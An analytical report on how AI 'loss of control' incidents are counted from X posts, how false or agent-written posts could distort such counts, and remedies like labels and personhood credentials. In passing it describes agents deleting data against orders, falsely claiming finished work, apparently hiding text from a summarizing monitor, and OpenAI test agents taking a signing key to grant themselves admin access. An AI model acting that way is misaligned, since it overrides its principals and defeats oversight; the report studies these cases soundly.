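### Counting posts on X

Records based on news miss most technical mishaps, since a coding agent that deletes one developer's files rarely makes the news. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, set up the Loss of Control Observatory to find such cases, with funding from AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The Observatory looked for "scheming", which the paper defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not share, and for related behavior such as openly ignoring instructions. The evidence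 is transcripts of AI conversations that users share on X as screenshots or links. The first run covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026.

| Step | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A program collects posts that mention AI, contain a word for misbehavior or alarm, and include an image or a chat link | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screen | A cheap language model removes clearly unrelated posts and keeps doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
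| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6 reads each post and its images and scores the evidence from 0 to 9; posts scoring 5 or more stay | 895 posts |
| Merging | Programs group posts about the same event, and a review corrects the larger groups | 698 incidents |

About one in 4,900 of the collected posts became an incident. The search is broad. Its alarm words include "wtf", "terrifying" and "skynet", and its AI terms include "moltbook", so an alarmed post with a screenshot from the agents' forum could match. The scoring instructions should then exclude jokes, advertising and role-play about AI consciousness.

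Most incidents only just met the cutoff score of 5. This score means that a post has clear evidence of behavior that looks like scheming or something related, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor, or there are doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182 incidents.

The incident that scored 8 is MJ Rathbun's attack on the Matplotlib maintainer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent acted outside its deployer's intentions. But the evidence for those intentions comes from the anonymous operator, so the most important point is uncertain even in the collection's strongest case.

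Merging posts about the same event keeps a popular story from being counted many times. The largest group contained 112 posts about an OpenClaw agent that deleted the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, while she told it to stop. This became one incident, which the AI Incident Database also lists. The programs match posts by the wording of their summaries, the product involved and the type of action, such as deleting data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the final check as manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it, so it is unclear how much of the checking people did.

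The Observatory found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI can't explain all of the growth. More use of agents might explain it. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and thousands of new users would produce more mishaps even if each agent behaved as well as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider this possible, along with more capable models and changes in what people report, but they can't choose between these explanations because nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations took place.

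### Four risks and no check on the account

Shaffer Shane and colleagues name four ways in which their incidents could be misleading, and describe a safeguard for each:

- **Fake transcripts.** Somebody may have doctored a screenshot. The scoring instructions filter out content where fakes are common, such as promotions, scams and memes, and tell the model to consider whether the evidence is plausible.
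- **False or exaggerated claims.** A real transcript may come with a misleading story. The model gives lower scores when the context is unclear or the user may have misread what happened.
- **Ordinary errors.** A model that deletes the wrong folder may simply have misunderstood. When in doubt, the scoring model must assume an error.
- **Experiments.** The behavior may come from a test. The model marks such cases, and the researchers leave them out of the count.

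All four safeguards consist mainly of instructions to the scoring model, which sees a single post with its images. For high scores, the model is instructed to imagine a skeptical researcher "seeing only this post". This is a reasonable way to filter out weak stories, but a careful fake is designed to convince someone who sees only the post.

None of the safeguards involves checking the account behind a post. To protect privacy, the researchers remove usernames, display names and user IDs before they examine the posts. The scoring model can flag a post as a joke, an advertisement or a jailbreak (an attempt to get around a model's safety training), but it has no flag for automated accounts or model-written text. The merging step doesn't compare accounts either, so one account that posted ten convincing stories about ten different events could add ten incidents. The researchers looked into the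 context of some high-scoring cases by hand, but they do not report how many, or whether they checked who had posted them. They could have checked, because their examples include each post's ID number.

The test of the scoring model has the same limitation, because the experts also worked from the posts and images alone. Two experts scored 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77. This shows that the model scores posts much as experts do, but a forgery that fooled the experts would probably fool the model too.

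Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some reports may be inauthentic and compare their count to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report side effects of medicines. No one can confirm every Yellow Card, but the reports are useful together. The comparison is fair for spotting problems that deserve a closer look. However, people who file a Yellow Card know they are making a report, and the regulator can ask them questions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting the person who posted as one of the extra checks for some uses.

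### What a screenshot or a chat link proves

A screenshot is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it. It may also be the only evidence available, because coding agents often work in a command window, with no conversation page to link to. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not report how many of the 698 incidents rest on screenshots.

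They put more trust in chat links, which open a copy of the conversation on the AI company's website, and write that such links "cannot be doctored or faked". This is right in the narrow sense that the reader can be fairly sure the company's chatbot produced those words. A link may also reveal an earlier request to play a villain, which a cropped screenshot would hide.

The link still can't show why the model wrote the words. Chat services let users save standing instructions and memories that influence the answers, and a shared page may not show them. The user may also have tried many times. If a model gives an alarming answer once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one, and can share it without the others. The link would be genuine, but it would give readers a badly distorted idea of how the model usually behaves. The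 Observatory recognizes this problem and instructs its scoring model to give zero to behavior that the user deliberately engineered.

The pipeline may not use the full conversations that make links valuable. The scoring model receives the post's text and images, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe no step that opens a link and passes on the conversation.

Another common kind of evidence is the AI's own confession. In at least six of the paper's examples, the AI admitted what it had done, often after the user confronted it. One agent recommended a design for a computer system, then agreed that it had done so out of "control bias", a wish to stay at the center of the system. Chatbots often agree with users who accuse them, so the admission is poor evidence of a motive. This weakness matters less where something else shows what happened, such as a configuration file that the agent changed.

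Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that transcripts need support from other sources, such as experiments and companies' internal data. Transcripts can establish that a behavior occurred, but not how common it is or what caused it.

### The counts since March

In August 2026, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) reported more than 300 incidents for July, almost twice as many as in June. The Chinese news report *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (IT之家, 2026) gave the exact numbers as 306 for July and 158 for June.

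July may have been the highest calendar month, but the Observatory had already counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 a day in July. June was probably a dip. IT之家 gives a total of 1,664 for 2026. If that total runs to the end of July, the first five months averaged 240 incidents each. If it also includes four weeks of August at July's pace, they averaged about 185, still more than June. Much of the "near doubling" was therefore a return to earlier levels.

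The Observatory does not appear to have announced a change of method between March and July, and The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) still describes a count based on users' reports on X. But the search terms in the March paper include "opus" and "sonnet" and not "mythos", the name of an Anthropic model that was in use by July. Either the Observatory has changed its method by updating the list, or the July count misses posts that call the model only by that name. A different scoring model could also move many incidents across the cutoff, because most of them scored right at it. Comparing the two periods properly would require running one version of the pipeline on both.

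Eastern Eye reports that the Observatory considers its figures a likely underestimate, because somebody has to notice an incident, recognize its importance and post about it. Most of the cases came from software developers. The Observatory is surely right that it misses many real incidents, but some of those it counts may be false. Nobody has measured how many, so the true number of incidents could be lower than the total.

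### Who relies on these records

The OECD presents its monitor as evidence for policymakers writing AI rules and standards. Paeth and colleagues recount that the editors of the AI Incident Database have advised governments and companies that want to build their own databases. The Royal Australian Air Force built a learning page on the Observatory's July count, and the page's aims include having readers discuss social media reports as evidence of real system failures. That is a sensible topic to discuss, but according to the page's summary, partial reporting suggests the true scale is higher.

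Researchers also build on these records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type of risk and severity of harm. Its results have been used in *Time* magazine and the 2026 *World Disasters Report*. In a small trial, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was only 0.31 on the scale the Observatory used. They were told to use only the reports, so a false allegation would have gone through the whole process unchallenged.

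Records also draw on one another. The OECD monitor contains an entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, that treats the Observatory's July tally as an AI incident in its own right. It calls all 300 cases "real-world incidents", and its automated explanation lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. The entry omits the paper's warnings about authenticity. If a false post were among the 300, it would be part of two records, and somebody who consulted both might take the second as confirmation of the first.

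Shaffer Shane and colleagues also want this kind of monitoring to inform emergency responses, which could range from a meeting with a model's developer to a government's use of emergency powers. They suggest a sudden spike in incidents should prompt further investigation. That would be the time to find out who had posted the reports.

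## How could agent accounts distort that record, and by how much?

Agent accounts could make AI incidents look more common than they are by inventing reports. They could also make them look rarer by burying true reports or giving readers a reason to dismiss them. Nobody has shown that either has happened to a count of AI incidents, but a small number of false posts could distort the largest count, the Loss of Control Observatory's. About 208 convincing false posts would have been enough to produce the whole unexplained rise in its figures in early 2026, when more than 53,000 posts a month were passing its first screen.

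In the table, "documented" means there are known cases in debate about AI behavior, and "documented outside AI debate" means the known cases are about other subjects.

| Route | Likely error in the record | Status | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reports | Too many incidents | Documented on Moltbook, but not in an incident count | Contact the poster and ask for the full session log |
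| One event told as several | Too many incidents | Hypothetical | Compare dates, details and posting accounts |
| True reports buried under junk | Too few incidents | Documented outside AI debate | Read a random sample of the unread queue |
| Apparent consensus | Depends on the operator's side | Documented outside AI debate | Examine network addresses and patterns of answers |
| True reports dismissed as bot work | Too few incidents | Documented outside AI debate | Judge the evidence instead of the prose |
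| Posts that journalists quote | Usually too many incidents | Documented | Trace each story to its first post |
| Posts that AI search tools repeat | Depends on the post | Documented outside AI debate | Look for evidence beyond the cited page |
| Posts that enter training data | Unknown | Hypothetical | Search the training data, which only developers can do |

### Invented reports

People have already fabricated posts about AI behavior, including some of the Moltbook posts that alarmed the public in early 2026. Agents also make things up. One owner said their agent had described a conversation that never took place. Nobody appears to have found any of these fabrications in an incident count.

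On other subjects, automated accounts have produced fake personal testimony in bulk. *Attack of the bots* describes an online health survey for men who have sex with men, which received 13 responses in its first six months. After the link appeared on social media in February 2023, more than 500 arrived in an hour and over 2,000 in a day. One question asked how time on apps made people feel about themselves, and 24 respondents gave identical answers, though a language model could easily have written 24 different ones. Chappell's *What the bot?* recounts that AI-powered bots posed as members of the public in a survey about the future of Perth, Australia.

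An invented report counts as an incident only if the Observatory's scoring model gives it at least 5 out of 9. Under the scoring rules, a post that makes a claim without evidence should get no more than 2, so the inventor needs a believable screenshot, which is easy to make. Honest witnesses may find it harder to supply one, because many professional developers can't share transcripts of confidential work.

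Shaffer Shane and colleagues include one screenshot that they say they cannot verify. It appears to show Claude trying to get hidden text past a second model that summarizes Claude's reasoning for users. They suggest studying the possibility in experiments, which is a sensible use of unverified evidence. But an unverifiable incident adds as much to a count as a well-supported one.

The most direct check is to ask the poster for the full session log. The account's age and earlier posts may also help. Not getting a reply would prove little, since many honest people ignore messages from strangers.

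### One event told as several

To avoid counting one event twice, the Observatory merges similar posts about the same product and type of action if they appeared within 60 days of each other. The researchers also had 14 widely shared incidents reviewed individually.

This works well when people share the same story. It would work less well if an operator told ten agents to retell one real event as their own experience, each with different wording and a different product. Those posts could be counted as ten incidents. No such case is known, but overcounting also happens without agents. The OECD's monitor, for example, listed the takeover of DseWiki three times. Merging can also make a count too low, because two developers who lose files to the same product in the same month might be counted as one incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge both errors.

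To tell a repeated story from a new one, a reviewer would need to know who saw the event and when. A group of accounts deserves a closer look if their supposedly separate experiences all match one earlier story.

### How many false posts would it take?

While the Observatory's count rose from 65 incidents in its first 32 days to 319 in its last 32, the number of posts that passed its first screen, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues call reports, rose from 31,159 to 53,449. If reports had turned into incidents at the same rate throughout, the last period would have produced

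65 × 53,449 ÷ 31,159 ≈ 111 incidents.

The last period had 319 incidents, 208 more than the baseline of 111. That excess equals 0.4% of the period's reports. If incidents had grown only as fast as negative posts about AI, which rose from 151,683 to 192,479, the baseline would be about 82 and the excess 237, still about 0.4% of reports.

So 208 false posts, or six or seven a day, could have produced the whole excess. This assumes that each post described a different event and that the scoring model accepted all of them. If it rejected some, the operator would have needed more:

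| Share of false posts that the scoring model accepts | False posts needed in 32 days | As a share of the period's reports |
|---|---|---|
| All | 208 | 0.4% |
| Half | 416 | 0.8% |
| One in ten | 2,080 | 3.9% |
| One in 479, the rate for all reports in the first period | About 99,700 | More than all of them |

The last row rules out agents that merely chatted about AI misbehavior as the cause of the rise, because too few of their posts would have counted. Only posts written to look like credible evidence could have caused it, and one person with an agent could produce six or seven of those a day.

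This calculation puts a bound on how easily false reports could distort the count, but it is not evidence that anyone posted them. There are several reasons to think the rise is real.

False posts would have been a large share of incidents, though a tiny share of reports. For the whole excess to be false, 208 of the 319 incidents, or 65%, would have to be invented. Such a large share would be easy to detect. If researchers investigated ten of the 319 at random and could expose only half of the false ones they looked at, they would still have about a 98% chance of exposing at least one. Shaffer Shane and colleagues investigated some cases by hand and do not report finding many fakes.

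The growing use of agents is also an obvious, ordinary cause of the rise. Besides OpenClaw, several models built for long tasks came out during the five months, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Claude Opus 4.6 in February. If more users led to more mishaps, the rise would still be real.

The content of the reports is also consistent with their being genuine. Many describe a coding agent that deleted data, ignored an instruction or claimed to have done work that it hadn't, and few scored 7 or more. Someone trying to frighten the public would probably have invented more dramatic stories, though a careful operator might choose dull ones because they are easier to believe. AISI has also seen agents break limits in tests where it had the full transcripts, so the reported behavior is plausible.

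The paper's statistical tests show that the increase from 2.0 to 10.0 incidents a day is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a p-value of about 5 in a trillion. They don't rule out a flood of false posts as the cause, because that would also produce a statistically significant increase.

A smaller number of false posts would weaken the result but not overturn it. If 10% of the last period's incidents were false and none of the first period's were, the increase would be 4.4-fold instead of 4.9-fold. If half were false, it would be about 2.5-fold, still more than the growth in reports.

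### True reports buried under junk

Large numbers of junk comments can also hide true reports. In June 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was taking public comments on flavored vaping products. The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* reports a claim by the watchdog group Regulator Watch that a bot submitted 255,000 anti-vaping comments in four days, before technical staff isolated four IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet). According to Tobacco Reporter's *Spam flavor* (2018), each comment followed one of four templates, and the agency had not published any of the hundreds of thousands of comments in its queue. Real people's comments were presumably in that queue too.

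Moderators can run out of time in the same way. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that r/biohackers, a Reddit community about self-experimentation, banned discussion of peptides because companies' fake posts about them had become overwhelming. The ban stopped the promotion, but it also stopped ordinary members from describing their experiences with peptides.

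The effect on the incident record would depend on who does the reading. The Observatory's first screen is a cheap model, so extra junk would mostly increase its computing bill. At the AI Incident Database, editors have to read the submissions, and their time already limits the number of entries, so a few thousand plausible submissions could delay real ones for months. Outsiders could see whether that was happening if the database published how many submissions were waiting and what a random sample of them contained.

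### A flooded consultation

Researchers doubt that many influence campaigns change people's minds, but a campaign can change a tally without persuading anyone. The best-documented example is a 2023 UK government consultation on smoking and youth vaping. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath studied it in *Tobacco Control*, using published reports and a freedom of information request.

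The UK government received 118,756 responses to its consultation on smoking and youth vaping between October 12 and December 6, 2023, according to *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The government identified 90,835 (76%) as coming from bots and analyzed the other 27,921. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all of the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, although the form had 27 boxes for written comments. All but two of the 90,835 answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

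With every response included, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. After the department removed the bots' responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions. If all 27,921 genuine respondents answered the question, about 16,500 identical fake answers would have been enough to wipe out the majority in favor, far fewer than the bots sent.

The department caught the flood because it was crude. The answers didn't fit the path a person filling in the form would follow, and many were duplicates sent at high speed from a small number of IP addresses. The consultation's page, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), shows that on October 16, four days after the consultation opened, the department added IP addresses to the personal information it said it collected. It is unclear whether the department had already noticed something odd.

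Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's work because it released the content of the flagged responses but withheld the technical data, citing exemptions in the freedom of information law. They also could not establish who sent the responses, though they thought the scale and consistency suggested a coordinated campaign and noted that the tobacco industry had organized such campaigns before.

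There is also no sign that a language model was involved. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*, and The Guardian both blamed AI, but the paper refers only to bots and automated responses, and a short script is enough to tick three boxes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) presents the case as the first documented evidence of its kind. If the reports about the FDA are right, bots had done something similar five years earlier, on the other side of the argument.

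The flood did not change the policy. The department excluded the fake responses, and Parliament later banned disposable vapes. A consultation on AI would be more exposed to a flood written by agents, because they could fill in the comment boxes in different words and send their answers slowly from many addresses. Maani warned The Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about". No consultation on AI is known to have been flooded this way.

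Even without bots, a consultation doesn't measure public opinion the way a poll does. Bot Mutiny notes that 665,989 of the 668,433 responses to an earlier UK consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, came through campaigns. Real people can send campaign responses, but the number of these responses mostly shows how well each side organized.

### True reports dismissed as bot work

The vaping debate also shows what happens when real people are taken for bots. San Diego State University's *Vaping Draws Strong Support From Bots* (2018) reports that more than 70% of the tweets in one study appeared to come from bots. After another report about vaping bots made headlines, vapers responded angrily under the hashtag #NotABot, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*. Vapekit, a vape shop with an interest in the matter, quotes a study of tweets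 from 2019 that found the backlash against regulation came from "real-life people who can vote".

A similar argument broke out over a European consultation on tobacco and nicotine. Génération Sans Tabac, a French-language anti-tobacco campaign, accuses manufacturers in *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* of presenting automatically generated responses as the views of citizens. An opinion piece in The Critic, a British magazine, replies that the evidence of spam is extremely weak, since phrases such as "harm reduction" have been common in public health for decades. Both sources are partisan, but people on the same side of an argument do share a vocabulary, so shared phrases are weak evidence of automation.

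In debate about AI, readers have wrongly taken people for bots, but there is no known case of investigators throwing out a real incident report for this reason. Suppose that 10 of the Observatory's 319 incidents were false, and that the Observatory removed every incident whose poster a bot detector flagged. With the 85% recall and 13% false positive rate used in the earlier examples, it would remove 8 or 9 false incidents and about 40 true ones. The count would fall to about 270, going from 3% above the true number of 309 to 13% below it.

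In general, if *F* incidents are false and *T* are true, the unfiltered count is too high by *F*. The filtered count differs from the truth by

0.15 × *F* − 0.13 × *T*.

Filtering improves the count only when *F* is more than about 11% of *T*, which means that more than one in ten counted incidents is false. If all 208 excess incidents were false, filtering would reduce the count from 319 to about 128, much closer to the true number of 111. Without knowing how many incidents are false, the Observatory can't tell whether filtering would make the count more or less accurate.

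The harm would be greater if, as seems likely, detectors flag people who write about AI more often than they flag other people. Requesting the session log when a post is flagged would be safer than deleting the incident, because a log can support a report whether a person or an agent wrote the post.

### What journalists, search tools and models repeat

Journalists have already quoted Moltbook posts that people wrote or promoted for their own purposes. A post is most likely to mislead journalists in the hours before anyone asks where it came from. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, measured that delay in two Reddit communities about agents: r/moltbook, which hosts a lot of speculation, and r/openclaw, where users mostly help each other run the software.

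The researchers collected 865 threads from January 1 to February 6, 2026, and searched the comments for web links or words such as "source", "proof" and "verify". Commenters who used these could have been asking for evidence or offering it. Threads in the top quarter by score counted as popular.

| | r/moltbook, popular | r/moltbook, other | r/openclaw, popular | r/openclaw, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
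| Threads | 112 | 336 | 118 | 299 |
| Threads with a cue | 33% | 16% | 54% | 35% |
| Median time to the first cue, where there was one | 4.21 hours | 0.34 hours | 0.00 hours | 0.00 hours |

On r/moltbook, the first cue took more than 12 times as long to appear in popular threads as in others. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that readers take a high score as a sign that someone else has already checked the story, so the first version becomes established before any evidence appears.

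The result is weaker than it sounds because the medians leave out threads that never had a cue, which were the majority in three of the four groups. Popular threads also stay active longer. A thread that is active for only an hour can't have its first cue after four hours, so some of the difference would appear even if readers were equally skeptical everywhere. Shi and DiFranzo did not adjust for this, and they say their analysis can't show whether popularity causes the delay.

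Among the r/moltbook threads with a cue (one of these words or a link), 27% of the popular ones had one within an hour, compared with 72% of the others. Recalculated to include every thread, their figures are about 9% for popular threads and 12% for the others, a much smaller gap. Within a day, about 27% of all popular threads had a cue, compared with 15% of all the others.

A median of 0.00 hours for r/openclaw means that at least half of the first cues appeared within about 18 seconds of the post. Hardly anyone reads a post and asks for evidence that fast, so many of these cues were probably automatic comments or links that the poster added. The study counted a post as popular if it scored at least 6 on r/moltbook or at least 3 on r/openclaw, far below the score of a viral post. The study does show that a reporter who finds an alarming thread in its first hour will usually find no comments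 discussing the evidence.

AI search tools may repeat a post without any such discussion. In a Cornell University study described by 404 Media, Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov tested research agents, which search the web and write answers with citations. About half of the agents' answers cited sites where users write the content, such as Reddit. The researchers added short promotional sentences to copies of real Reddit comments, and as few as 13 words could change the answers. After they added a line praising a restaurant to a comment about food in Austin, the agent recommended the restaurant and linked to the thread.

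The study simulated the changes and posted nothing on the live site, so it shows what a planted comment could do once a tool retrieves it. On the real web, moderators might delete the comment or the tool might never find it. But marketers are already trying to plant such comments, and OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* lists the spam on r/biohackers as an AI incident.

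The same technique should work for claims about AI behavior. Someone could write a comment that closely matches the question "Has this model ever threatened a user?", and a search tool might repeat the comment with a link. Nobody has documented this. A researcher who followed the link would find a real comment by a real account, and Zhang told 404 Media that a planted comment would be hard to recognize from its text alone. The researcher would need other evidence that the event happened.

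False reports may also end up in the text that developers use to train new models. A model trained on many stories about agents hiding from their owners might produce similar stories, or act on them when given tools. An invented incident could then lead to a real one, with an authentic transcript. How often this might happen is unknown, and only the developers can search their training data for the original post.

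## Would labels, proof of personhood or developers' logs do better than detection?

Developers' logs would do much better than detection for agents that run on a developer's servers, because a log can show which model wrote a post and what instructions it had. A label identifies an agent only if its operator is willing to disclose it, and proof of personhood only limits how many accounts one person can run. All three methods need the cooperation of people or companies that often have a reason to refuse.

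| Method | What it would prove | Who has to cooperate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on an account or post | Somebody has declared it to be AI | The operator or the agent's supplier | Deceptive operators leave it off, and impostors claim it |
| Proof of personhood | A real person opened the account and has no other on that site | Users, an issuer and the platform | The person hands the account to an agent |
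| Signed agent identity | A message came from whoever holds a particular key | The agent's supplier and the platform | Unsigned agents pass as people, and keys leak |
| Developer's log | Which model produced the words, and from what instructions | The developer | The developer keeps quiet, or has no log |

### What the law requires

The European Union has the broadest labeling law, Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it did not postpone Article 50, apart from a narrow exception for older systems that generate content.

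Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, suppliers of AI systems that interact with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count social media bots and coding agents among these systems. The Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The guidelines are not binding, but fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

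If crabby-rathbun had followed this rule, Shambaugh would have known from the start whom to ask about the attack on him. But the duty falls on the supplier, and the operator of an agent like OpenClaw can rewrite the agent's instructions. Suppliers of open-source agents must also comply, but suppliers of components alone, such as a model, do not have to.

People and organizations that use AI have a separate duty to disclose AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A post about an AI incident would probably qualify, since the Commission's examples include consumer safety and scientific developments. The duty doesn't apply to private individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which probably exempts most hobbyists with an agent. It also doesn't apply if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the text, beyond correcting its spelling, and a named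 person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Act does not cover systems built solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A new version of the Zurich experiment might therefore not have to label anything, though research ethics rules would still apply. Platforms that only carry other people's posts have no duty under Article 50, but the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels. A separate EU law asks the largest platforms to consider marking deceptive images, audio and video, but that provision does not mention text.

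Article 50 also requires suppliers to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Systems that were on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply. One common technique uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves at each word, and nudges the model toward one half. Suppose that people choose favored words 50% of the time and the marked model does so 70% of the time. In a comment of *T* words, the model's excess of favored words, measured in standard deviations, averages

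z = (0.7*T* − 0.5*T*) ÷ (0.5√*T*) = 0.4√*T*.

For a 25-word comment, the z-score is 2, which about one human comment in 44 would reach by chance. For a 200-word comment it is 5.7, which about one in 130 million would reach by chance. Such marks are therefore far more useful for essays than for short replies. Rewriting the text weakens them. A person who had a chatbot rewrite a comment would also leave the same mark as an agent.

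American laws cover much less. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) summarizes California's existing law, which forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An agent that posed as a local resident to sway a ballot measure on a data center could break this law. It could invent an AI incident legally under the same law, as long as it wasn't selling anything or trying to influence a vote.

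According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 410* (2025), lawmakers in 2018 were mainly worried about commerce and politics. AB 410, a bill to widen the disclosure rules, stalled in committee in August 2025.

Other states focus on customers. According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, Utah's general rule covers businesses that use generative AI with a consumer in connection with a transaction. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads every state AI disclosure law it examined, except New York's, as covering only one-to-one exchanges between chatbots and consumers, which would exclude public threads. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect in 2027. Those laws are meant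 to protect the chatbots' users, particularly minors.

### What a missing label means

X lets the owner of an automated account add a label that names the account of the person responsible, and Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has a checkbox for automated accounts. Both labels depend on the owner choosing to use them. Labels can also be false, as on Moltbook, which in effect labels every account as an AI even though people have posed as agents there.

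An account without a label could belong to a person or to an agent whose operator ignored the rule. If 60 of the 100 agents in the earlier example of 2,000 accounts carried labels, the share of agents among the remaining accounts would fall from 5% to about 2%. A detector with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 13% would then flag 34 agents and 247 people, so only 12% of its flags would be right, compared with 26% before. Labels would make the thread more transparent overall, but any accusation against an unlabeled account would be less likely to be true.

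The unlabeled agents would be the ones whose operators had chosen to hide them. Labeled agents could still help researchers measure a detector's recall, but only if hidden agents behave similarly.

### One person, one account

Proof of personhood has people show that they are people. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues set out an influential design in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks that somebody is a real person who has not enrolled before and gives them one credential, a secret that stays on their phone.

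When a forum asks, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. It also sends a pseudonym calculated from the secret and the forum's name. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on the same forum, so the forum would notice an attempt to open a second account. Another forum receives a different pseudonym, so the two can't match up their users, and the issuer can't see where anybody has used the credential.

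Proof of personhood would seriously hinder operators who run many accounts. The Zurich researchers, who used 34, would have needed 34 people willing to lend their credentials. Faking incident reports would also become harder. One person could write the roughly 208 convincing posts needed to produce the unexplained rise in the Loss of Control Observatory's count. But if the Observatory checked accounts and counted only one incident per person, the operator would need about 208 people.

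The objections are serious:

- **Privacy.** The mathematics protects people from being tracked, but the issuer still has to identify them once. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to the scans in March 2024. An engineer who wants to report a dangerous AI system at work may not trust any such scheme, however sound its design.
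- **Exclusion.** People without identity documents, a suitable phone or an enrollment office nearby could lose their place in the discussion. Accepting several issuers would help them, but then one person might collect several credentials.
- **Delegation.** A verified person can hand the account to an agent, or rent it to somebody else. MJ Rathbun's operator appears to have been one person running one agent, and could have passed the check easily.

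No large public forum appears to require a proof-of-personhood credential from every commenter in 2026, and the checks platforms do run prove less. Since July 2025, for example, Reddit has asked users in Britain for a selfie or an identity document before they can see adult material. This shows that an adult was present once, but not that the adult has only one account or writes the posts. The face checks that Reddit was reportedly considering in March 2026 could have the same weakness unless the company compared each face with all the others, which would worsen the privacy problem.

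### Agents that sign their messages

Agents could also prove that they are agents. The supplier creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the receiving site checks the signature with the published one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests this way. Signatures would make it harder to impersonate a well-known company's agent, as somebody did by making a Moltbook account look like xAI's Grok.

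A valid signature shows who holds the key. If a supplier uses one key for all its customers' agents, the signature identifies the supplier but not the operator. Even an operator's own key would not show whether the operator had dictated the post. Keys can also be stolen. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's later technical report, some of its agents recovered a signing key for an internal service and used it to give themselves administrator access. OpenAI had also given many research agents the same login for that service, so the login could not be used to tell them apart.

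Signatures have the same gap as labels, because an unsigned post could come from a person or from an agent that didn't sign. To close the gap, a forum would have to refuse every post that has neither an agent's signature nor a proof of personhood. Every human member would then need a credential, with all the objections that raises, and a verified member could still paste in an agent's words.

### How OpenAI's agents were identified

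On July 16, 2026, the AI company Hugging Face announced that agents had broken into its servers. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It could tell that agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on. It suggested that they ran on a hosted model whose safety rules somebody had bypassed, or an unrestricted model that anyone can download.

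Both suggestions were wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running them in a cybersecurity test. Most used a research model that OpenAI had never released, so no outsider could have had samples of its output to compare.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it does not know the model |
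| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacts the company |
| 21 | OpenAI (2026) announces that its models were responsible |

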